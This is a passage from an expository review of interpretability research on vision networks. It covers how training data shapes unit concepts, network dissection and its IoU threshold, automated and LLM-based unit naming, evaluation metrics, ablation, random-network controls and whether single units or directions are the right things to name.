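Retraining gives more direct evidence, because it changes the task while starting from the same units. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues continued training the object network on Places. One conv5 unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall unit, after stages that the automatic method labelled "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which are useful for recognising a pasture or a corral. When they retrained the scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog units.

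In the object network, 139 of 256 units kept their concept after the network was fine-tuned on scenes, and 135 units in the scene network kept theirs after it was fine-tuned on objects. Zhou and colleagues sorted the object network's other 117 units by what their old and new concepts had in common.

| What stayed similar | Units |
| --- | --- |
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Kind of object | 13 |
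| Nothing clear | 8 |

So a unit's name can change completely while much of the visual pattern the unit responds to stays the same. A white dog and a waterfall have little in common to a person, but both are white and have a rough texture.

Zhou and colleagues also point to a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. It developed almost no colour units, which they take as a sign that units represent what the task requires. This is weak evidence, because the network's input contains no colour for a unit to respond to.

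Training creates a distinction within a layer when the distinction helps with the training task. Telling several kinds of lamp apart evidently helps a network recognise rooms, but telling an oak from an ash doesn't help it recognise a forest if both trees suggest one. An ecologist could therefore find six lamp units in such a network and none for the tree species they want to count. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues noted that only objects that are informative for the particular scene task will emerge. A missing unit doesn't prove that the information is missing, because several units may carry it together, but there is less reason to expect the information when the task doesn't need it.

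However, the number of training categories is a poor guide to how much a layer holds. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with networks trained on fewer, broader ones, and finds that even very coarse categories can produce representations that resemble people's. This result calls for some caution because the main set of coarse labels was made by dividing up the representations of an already trained network, so the labels may have passed on some of what that network had learned.

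### The units that detect no object

In the 2014 comparison, some units in the scene network's pool5 layer detected objects such as lamps and buildings, but 115 of the 256 units (45%) detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have left these units unfinished, or that the network may also describe scenes by textures and parts of objects. They say they can't rule out other kinds of representation working alongside the object units.

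Their remark that the useful parts of a face need not have names suggests that some of the 115 units may respond to something definite that has no name. The labelling task would be bad at finding such units, because workers have to enter a word or phrase, and a worker may see that 60 images belong together without being able to say why. A low precision can therefore mean either that the unit responds to a jumble or that the worker chose a poor description of something consistent.

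Any count of "interpretable" units depends on both the network and the vocabulary of the people naming the units. Mechanical Turk workers can name a unit that responds to lamps. A radiologist or a botanist might name some units that those workers could not, although there is no reason to expect many such units in a network trained on rooms and streets.

### Each network on the other's ground

If the layers differ in content, each network's features should work better on the kind of picture it was trained on. The Places paper tests this on eight smaller collections. Zhou and colleagues ran each collection through both networks, recorded the 4,096 activations at fc7, and trained a linear classifier on them. A linear classifier gives each unit a weight and adds up the results, so it can use only information that is already easy to read from the activations. It had few training examples, such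 as 50 photographs per category for SUN397 and 30 for the two Caltech collections.

| Test collection | Content | Scene network (%) | Object network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUN397 | scenes | 54.3 | 42.6 |
| MIT Indoor67 | indoor scenes | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| Scene15 | scenes | 89.9 | 84.1 |
| SUN Attribute | properties of scenes | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| Caltech101 | objects | 65.3 | 87.7 |
| Caltech256 | objects | 45.3 | 67.0 |
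| Action40 | human actions | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Event8 | events | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The scene network does better on all four scene collections. The object network does better on three of the other four, and the two are nearly tied on the fourth, Event8. The scene network had some advantage because Places took its categories from SUN's list. Even so, the object network falls less far behind outside its own domain. It trails by about 12 points on SUN397, while the scene network trails by about 22 on Caltech256.

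These results are for fc7, which is above the convolutional layers. But in 2017, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on the last convolutional layer of several networks and found the same pattern.

One network can handle both objects and scenes. In the Places paper, Zhou and colleagues also trained VGG, a deeper network than AlexNet, on the ImageNet and Places categories together. It averaged 81.5% over the eight collections, against 77.1% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone and 73.2% for the one trained on 365 Places categories. On SUN397 it came within 1.5 points of the Places-trained network. This suggests that the object network is weak on scenes more because it had no scene labels to learn from than because it lacked room for scene features.

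### Encoders trained without category labels

Developers train many current networks without category labels, as general-purpose encoders whose activations other systems use. DINO trains a network to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same photograph. CLIP trains on images paired with captions. These networks avoid some of the bias of a fixed list of categories, but the choice of images and captions does much of what the list did to shape what they learn.

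The nearest modern equivalent of the 2014 experiment comes from robotics. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision transformer on four collections of 241,000 images each, which removes the difference in dataset size that complicates the 2014 comparison. The object images came from ImageNet and had an average of 1.7 objects each, while the scene images came from COCO and had an average of 7.3. The other two collections came from the web and from first-person video.

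DINO and a related method, iBOT, mostly did best when trained on ImageNet. When trained on scenes, they got much worse at guiding a robot arm and also got worse at separating objects from their surroundings. Wen and colleagues measured this second ability by comparing the networks' attention with the outlines of objects, and it had a correlation of 0.72 with the robot's success.

That looks like the opposite of the 2014 result, in which training on scene photographs produced more object units. The labels probably make the difference. Detecting a bed helps a network label a photograph "bedroom". DINO is trained without labels, to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Two crops of a dog photograph both show the dog, but two crops of a kitchen may show a kettle and a chair, so this training does little to make the network separate those objects. The two studies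 also used different measures, since Wen and colleagues did not count units.

Wen and colleagues also show that the number of clusters can decide the size of the pieces a network picks out. iBOT sorts image patches into clusters, normally 8,192, which capture very fine patterns. With 512 clusters, whole objects begin to appear, though still without a consistent meaning. Their own method, which builds on this, learned whole objects from object and scene photographs but finer parts from first-person video. An expert whose terms refer to parts would want to know which kind of images a network had trained on.

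Training with captions also affects which distinctions a network's features capture. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, so the only difference was that CLIP also used captions. Linear classifiers on the two networks' features did about equally well on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP did better on car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions, but this is too general, because DINO was two points ahead on flowers. Captions presumably help where their writers make the distinction. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, notes that captions rarely mention exact pose, contact or distances, so caption training does not push an encoder to represent them.

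Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP separates images of different letters and digits better than DINO, which is trained without captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* that a network can learn about text without captions. They trained one DINO-type network on two billion web images and another on only the 1.3% of those images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training equal. On questions about charts and text in images, the first network scored an average of 26.8 and the second 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP network trained on the full set. The second network scored about two points lower than the first on general questions.

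This is encouraging for a domain expert, because a suitable choice of pictures can teach a network distinctions that nobody labelled, though the suitable pictures aren't always the obvious ones. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of DINOv3 on scans of the retina. Both have the same architecture, but one was trained on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs and the other on 493 million satellite images. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small add-on to mark what an eye doctor would mark. They scored the result by Dice, which is twice the area of overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

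On wide-angle scans, the satellite version scored 42.5% for haemorrhages (bleeding) and the photograph version 37.3%. For blood vessels, the scores were 47.9% and 46.4%, and the two versions tied on vessels in ordinary retinal photographs. Budimir and colleagues had expected satellite images to help because rivers and roads branch and wind like vessels. That reasoning applies more to vessels than to haemorrhages, but the gain was larger for haemorrhages. On a set of retinal photographs with four kinds of lesion and the optic disc marked, the satellite version averaged 48.0%, while two networks trained on retinal images scored 43.2% and 42.4%. Training on the expert's own kind of image therefore doesn't guarantee better features.

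*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that the version of DINOv3 trained on photographs does well on some medical tasks but poorly on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, which show metabolic activity. The paper suggests that training on photographs of objects has tuned the features to shapes and structures, but the benchmark didn't test this hypothesis by changing the training data.

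Features that classify objects well may still be hard to link to words. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) attached word representations to several frozen encoders, some trained on children's head-camera video and others off-the-shelf. All the encoders classified the test objects almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how well they supported word learning when the training video was as cluttered as a child's real surroundings.

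### What networks share

The strongest evidence against a lasting effect of the training data comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects through 162 networks and measured how similar every pair of photographs was in each network's second-to-last layer. They then broke each network's similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals or one with high values for food, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Differences in training data, architecture and training method did not explain which networks had more of the widely shared dimensions.

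The contradiction is smaller than it seems. The test photographs show subjects such as household objects and animals, which would have appeared in nearly all of these networks' training data, and they can't be used to test whether a network distinguishes two kinds of lesion. Two networks can also have the same number of shared dimensions and differ in the rest.

Those remaining dimensions are harder to name. Mahner and colleagues showed online participants the 64 top photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked whether they had a meaning or an appearance in common. Participants found no common property in 4% of the most widely shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed as much to a network's pattern of similarities as the most shared ones, so they can't be dismissed as noise from training.

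## How a unit gets a name, and how the name is tested

Naming units by hand is too slow for networks with thousands of units in a layer. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues instead used an automatic method called network dissection. Most later naming methods either extend it or try to avoid its limitations.

### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat naming as a matching problem. They merged several collections of labelled photographs into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact regions of the image, and a pixel can have several, so a dark pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then does the following for each unit:

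1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image, interpolating between the values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with the labelled region of every concept.
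6. Name the unit after the best-matching concept, if the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) is the mask of unit *u* for image *x*, *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the region labelled with concept *c*, and the bars denote the number of pixels. A unit with an IoU above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept.

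This threshold is low. Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the concept covers 600, and they share 40. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 40 = 960 pixels, so the IoU is 40/960, or 0.042, and the unit passes. Yet 90% of the unit's mask lies outside the concept, and the mask misses 93% of the concept.

Still, chance would give a much smaller overlap. If those 400 pixels are the top 0.5%, the whole collection has 80,000 pixels, and a randomly placed mask of the same size would overlap the concept by about 3 pixels. An overlap of 40 is about 13 times that. So a unit that passes probably has something to do with the concept, but it may locate the concept very poorly.

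The fixed 0.5% also means that a concept covering more than about an eighth of the total area can't reach 0.04, even if the unit never fires outside it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

### How often people accept the labels

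To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues showed online raters 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Units people could name | Human labels accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
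| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

These percentages cover only the units for which people had already found a good description. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. The figure at conv1 is low partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39% of the labels for texture units, compared with 96% of the human labels.

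The detectors follow the order the workers found in 2014, with colours and textures in the early layers and objects and parts in the later ones. In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a version of the method with 1,825 concepts and a 1% threshold to a VGG-16 network trained on Places. Its last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The number of kinds of part peaked two layers earlier, at 25.

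The training task also affects which concepts units detect. Networks that learn without labels tend to have many texture detectors and few object detectors. One exception is a network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, which has units for cars and heads, both of which make noise. The number of units matters as well. When Bau and colleagues tripled the size of conv5 to 768 units in 2017, they found many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

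### "Crosswalk" or "horizontal lines"

Network dissection labeled one conv4 unit in the scene network "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines". Both names can fit the same images, because the stripes of a crosswalk can look like a stack of horizontal lines. But only a unit for horizontal lines should also respond to window blinds and staircases, so the top images can't show which name is right unless they include some of these.

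In other cases one name is clearly better. The method labeled a first-layer unit in the object network "sky", while people called it "blue". The unit's receptive field is 11 pixels wide, which is too small to distinguish the sky from blue paint. It was labeled "sky" because the blue patches in Broden that activate it most are often sky.

Naming a unit therefore means choosing among descriptions that fit, and the vocabulary limits the choice. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. Broden consists of ordinary photographs, so it would be of little use for naming the units of a chest X-ray network, even if every unit matched a radiological term perfectly.

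### Names made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extend a fixed vocabulary by combining its words into formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so at each step the search keeps the ten with the highest IoU and joins each of them to further concepts with AND, OR or NOT.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on Places. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because the search can keep a shorter formula if the longer ones are no better. But the formulas also correct mistakes. Unit 106 had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17, and it included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball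 courts, among others, but excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds, and "bullring" was the single concept that matched it best.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The other 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, but for 28 of these, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One such formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images for this unit all contain vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Someone who read only the formula would probably call the unit polysemantic, even though the images make it easy to understand.

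Naming units with formulas also has practical limits. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for naming methods, notes that the method still needs images in which concepts are outlined and mainly suits convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still uses formulas but does not limit them to a fixed vocabulary.

### Free-text descriptions

MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase for each unit. Its training data are 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit from its 15 top images. MILAN picks the description *d* that maximises

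$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where *E* is the set of highlighted image regions, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe them as *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. The second term, with a weight *λ* of 0.2, penalises phrases that would fit almost anything.

This allows names such as "splashes of water", for which Broden has no equivalent. On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for text similarity to people's descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection. MILAN can misdescribe unfamiliar subjects, and it described one unit for brass instruments as noodle dishes. It also left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. The scores measure only agreement with people who had seen just the top images, so if those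 images misled them, a description with a perfect score would be wrong too.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to find which entry in a long list of words best fits the images that activate a unit, so it doesn't require collecting descriptions. The list can be any length and can include domain terms, but CLIP must be able to match those terms to images.

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large multimodal models, which take in images and write text, to name units. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested this on artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite images. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature and others that don't, and asked for a label. GPT-4.1 then used the label to predict which of up to 200 new images would activate the feature. Most of the features came from a sparse autoencoder,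 so the results may not hold for single units.

They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the activating images and raises few false alarms. Guessing would give about 50%. The best settings gave 67% for faces, 70% for tissue and 71% for satellite images.

A poor label can mean that the model is bad at naming or that the feature is hard to name. Meissen and colleagues also tested the model on facial attributes with known names. The model's labels scored 85%, and the correct names scored 88%. The model therefore does almost as well as it can when a suitable word exists, and many of the other features probably have no short description that fits them well. The model may also be missing subtler patterns, though, especially in tissue.

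The choice of images mattered a lot. For tissue, picking the most strongly activating images lowered the score from 70% to 64%. One feature responded to weak staining, but its most strongly activating images were empty slides, from which a person or model is unlikely to guess "weak staining". Generating pairs of images that differ only in the feature, such as the same face with and without glasses, helped for faces but did worse on tissue and satellite images than using random images for contrast. For a satellite feature like "open water", it isn't even clear what the opposite should look like. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the idea of contrasting images to another medical subject, skin lesions.

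Showing the model a heat map of where a feature is active also helps. In early results from *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), this typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

Newer models don't fully replace people either. Mahner and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna describe the 1,059 dimensions that their participants had rated. The researchers used these descriptions to classify each dimension as having a shared meaning, a shared appearance, both or neither. The classifications matched the human majority for only 52% of the dimensions. The models' scores followed the human votes more closely for shared meaning (a correlation of 0.76) than for shared appearance (0.54).

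### Scores that flatter a name

Papers on naming units use many different scores, and some give bad names high marks. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give a small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. A collection has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet".

| Name | Share of firings that fit the name | Share of named things that fire | IoU |
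| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A test that checks only whether the name fits what the unit fires on gives "animal" a perfect score, although the name is too broad. The 2014 study measured precision this way, and the raters who judged network dissection's labels had the same limitation. A test that checks only whether the unit fires on the named things gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, although both are too narrow. IoU penalizes both errors, so "pet" scores highest.

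Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In one, they removed half of a concept's labels at random; in the other, they added extra labels. Each time, they checked whether the score fell as it should. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The better-known AUC failed. It is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. In a large collection where pets are rare, "dog" would get a nearly perfect AUC for the pet unit, because cats are only a tiny share of the images without dogs.

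This matters for current methods, including *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026). A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another name, for ten rounds. In one case the search began with "pool table", moved to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more, and then tried the broader "physical exercise". Because the method needs no fixed vocabulary, it can find concepts that nobody thought to list.

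On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the names from *LINE* had an average AUC of 0.97, against 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each image fits the name. For *LINE* it was 0.081, the highest of the four methods compared on that network, but this accounts for less than 1% of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall may come from SigLIP, the network that scored the fit. Even so, an AUC of 0.97 clearly doesn't mean the name predicts the unit's activation on ordinary images. The two scores can also rank methods differently. On the ResNet-50 trained on Places, Describe-and-Dissect had a lower AUC than *LINE* (0.84 against 0.94) but a higher correlation (0.057 against 0.036).

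### The butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) challenged the names of units most directly, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of more than 5,000 units in conv5 and the two layers above it.

One unit in fc6, the first layer above the convolutional ones, looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. The 2014 study required only 0.75. But the collection has 1,241 images of monarchs, so 95% of them fall outside the top 60, and 72 don't activate the unit at all.

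Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs, but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate (the share of monarchs above the threshold) minus the false-positive rate (the share of all other images above it). The unit's highest informedness is 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Yet they report that more than 99% of the images that activate the unit at that threshold are not monarchs.

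It's easy to misread this number, and the paper invites it by calling it a "false alarm rate", which it defines elsewhere as the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate can't be anywhere near 99%. At most 94% of the monarchs activate the unit, so with an informedness of 0.82, the false-positive rate is at most about 12%. The 99% is the share of firings that are wrong, and this depends on how common monarchs are:

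$$\text{share wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,F}{(1-\pi)\,F + \pi H}$$

where *π* is the proportion of monarchs in the collection, *F* the false-positive rate and *H* the hit rate. The table uses *F* = 0.12 and *H* = 0.94 throughout.

| Proportion of monarchs | Share of firings that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 0.17% (the actual collection) | 98.7% |
| 1% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 11% |

The result for the actual collection is slightly below the reported 99%, an unimportant difference. With the same threshold, the unit is wrong nearly every time in one collection and right nearly nine times out of ten in another, so the 99% reflects the rarity of monarchs more than the quality of the unit. It's still the relevant number for anyone who wants to use the unit as an alarm, including in radiology, where many of the things a radiologist looks for are rare.

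Other results in the paper don't depend on rarity. For each unit, Gale and colleagues measured the share of a category's images that activate it more than every image from outside the category. The highest share was 8%, again for monarchs. They also criticised a score that compares a category's average activation with the average for everything else. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", though orangutans were the largest group among its top images.

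They also looked at units that network dissection had named "bus". In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most, although on average buses activated it about three times as strongly as other images. A few of the other images may have an unlabelled bus in the background, but that hardly explains the absence of buses from the top 100.

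The paper also found that under 5% of hidden units gave pictures that people could name. For each unit, five or six people looked at 100 synthetic images and said whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of them said yes for 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units, compared with 59% of output units. In network dissection's evaluation, people could name 194 of 256 conv5 units, and most of the gap probably comes from the difference in task. Gale and colleagues' participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit whose images were all clearly striped counted as a failure. The study also used synthetic images, which help people less than photographs do, and a network trained on objects rather than scenes.

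### Switching named units off

A unit can be a poor detector on its own and still matter to the network. Ablation, which here means setting a unit's output to zero, can show whether the unit matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed units one at a time and measured the largest drop in accuracy for any single category. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units in groups.

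"Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network" ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene network by how much each one mattered for recognising a given scene. For "ski resort", the top four units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed (53.3% before, 52.6% after).

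They then kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, and accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across scenes, removing a scene's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on small groups of units for each scene, but weaker evidence that the units' names are right. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on the scene and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but people are good at finding such connections, and a label like "white" might have seemed just as sensible. A stricter test would be to predict from a unit's name which scenes the network will recognize less accurately without it, and then remove the unit.

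The same paper comes closer to this with generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. Bau and colleagues chose which units to switch by their names. Switching off 20 tree units in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The generator filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units could add a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky. The names did predict the effects of switching the units, although a unit that helps draw a tree does a different job from one that recognises a tree.

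A drop in accuracy after ablation shows that a unit matters, but ablation can also miss important units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that networks often have several pathways that can each do the same job, so removing one may change nothing.

### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, while Bau and colleagues conclude that they have many, but their measurements are surprisingly similar. Bau and colleagues' best-documented example is a unit for airplanes in the scene network, with an IoU of 0.09. They tested it on ImageNet and got a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else) of 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues present as a failed detector, has an informedness of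 0.82 and would have a balanced accuracy of 91%. It therefore does better than the airplane unit, which Bau and colleagues present as a success, though the airplane unit had the harder task because its network was never given an airplane label.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if it matches a concept better than the alternatives and the network uses it. Gale and colleagues want the unit's firing to indicate that the object is present. They admit that this is partly a question of terminology, and suggest a reasonable minimum: the unit should fire for most images of the category, and most of the images it fires for should belong to that category.

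The snow unit of a scene network can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. It provides some evidence of snow, which later layers combine with the outputs of many other units. The name helps explain why the network's output shifted towards "ski resort". But an ecologist who mapped snow cover from that unit alone would get an inaccurate map.

### Names for random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested a very large number of points without correcting for the number of tests, so some points appeared to respond by chance.

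Network dissection compares every unit with 1,197 concepts and keeps the best match, which can fit by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the evidence comes from language models. In the paper's own example, a simple analysis of 300 film reviews finds activations in a random-weight language network that seem to track whether a review is positive.

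The obvious control is to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network and count the names it produces. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet in 2017, and it came last among the networks they compared. A name from an untrained network can still be correct. A random filter in the first layer may well respond to blue, which makes "blue" an accurate description even though training had nothing to do with it. Other controls are narrower. Resetting just one block of layers, for example, shows whether a name depends on what that block learned.

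Random directions are another useful comparison. Zhou and colleagues mixed the 256 units of conv5 at random, so that each new "unit" was a weighted combination of the old ones. The top images for one of these looked like a very consistent set of heads, and anyone would have named it "head". But its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit, which nobody could have known from the top images alone.

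In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built such checks into the naming. They studied networks that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They listed the possible names, such as "gripper near the bowl", in advance and used one set of recorded runs to assign them to features. A feature kept its name only if, on new runs, the concept was present nearly every time the feature fired and the feature fired on enough of the concept's occurrences. Many features from a sparse autoencoder kept their names. None of the network's single neurons did, the same result as for random directions.

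## Whether single units are the right thing to name

Single neurons failed Ahmed and colleagues' test, which suggests that units may be the wrong things to name. A layer's output at one position is a list of numbers, one per unit. The next layer works with weighted sums of these numbers, so it can use any weighted combination, or direction, as easily as a single unit. The training procedure does not require a concept to be represented by one unit rather than spread over ten.

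### Rotating a layer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activate single units with those that most activate random directions, and saw no difference in how meaningful the two sets looked. They concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. Bau and colleagues took this as their default assumption and tested it in 2017 on conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet.

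"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" replaced a layer's 256 units with 256 random combinations of them and tested the combinations as if they were units. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the combinations should match about as many concepts as the original units did, though different ones. They matched 80% fewer. When the change was applied gradually, the number of matched concepts fell as the change grew.

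Together, the combinations formed a rotation, which preserves all distances between activation vectors and which a reverse rotation undoes exactly. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output for image *x*, *Q* the rotation, *Q*<sup>T</sup> its reverse and *g* the rest of the network, then

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^{T}Q f(x))$$

A network that receives the rotated numbers can rotate them back and classify every photograph exactly as before. The rotation therefore preserves all of the layer's information, even though most of the names given to its units no longer apply.

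Two units are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose unit A outputs 10 for any photograph with a lamp, unit B outputs 10 for any photograph with a bed, and both output 0 otherwise. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into

$$C = \frac{A+B}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad D = \frac{B-A}{\sqrt 2}$$

| Photograph | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp only | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Bed only | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
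| Both | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who knows C and D can still recover A, as (C − D)/√2. But C is positive for three photographs, of which two show a lamp and two show a bed, so its IoU with each concept is 2/3. D is positive for only one of the two photographs with a bed, so its IoU with "bed" is 1/2. A and B each scored 1. With 256 units, the new units match the concepts far less well, because each one mixes all the old units, with a typical weight of only about 1/16 each.

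This is strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion, at least for this layer. They may have seen no difference because they judged by top images, which can mislead, as they did when Zhou and colleagues' random mixture looked like a head detector. Units are likely special because the network sets negative values to zero one unit at a time, which treats the units differently from every other direction.

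But random directions are a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show whether a carefully chosen set of directions would match more concepts than the units do.

### Concepts with no unit of their own

Fong and Vedaldi looked for such directions in *Net2Vec* (2018). For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the feature maps marked the concept's region as well as possible. They then compared this sum with the best single unit. Most concepts needed several units, and one unit often helped to encode several concepts. Combinations have a built-in advantage in this comparison, since the best single unit is one of them. A learned combination also shows only that the layer contains information about the concept, and the network may not use that information.

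*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for CLIP. A few famous people and characters, such as Lady Gaga and Spiderman, have their own unit, but CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises with a combination of units.

Other units seem to respond to too many concepts. A well-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Kim and colleagues describe vision transformers as even more polysemantic than convolutional networks. In their blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated sparse autoencoder features as more interpretable than single neurons in every layer. The features also explained the network's output better. On Kim and colleagues' measure, small sets of features accounted for 94% of a label-trained transformer's behaviour, compared with 61% for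 sets of neurons.

### Three features in two units

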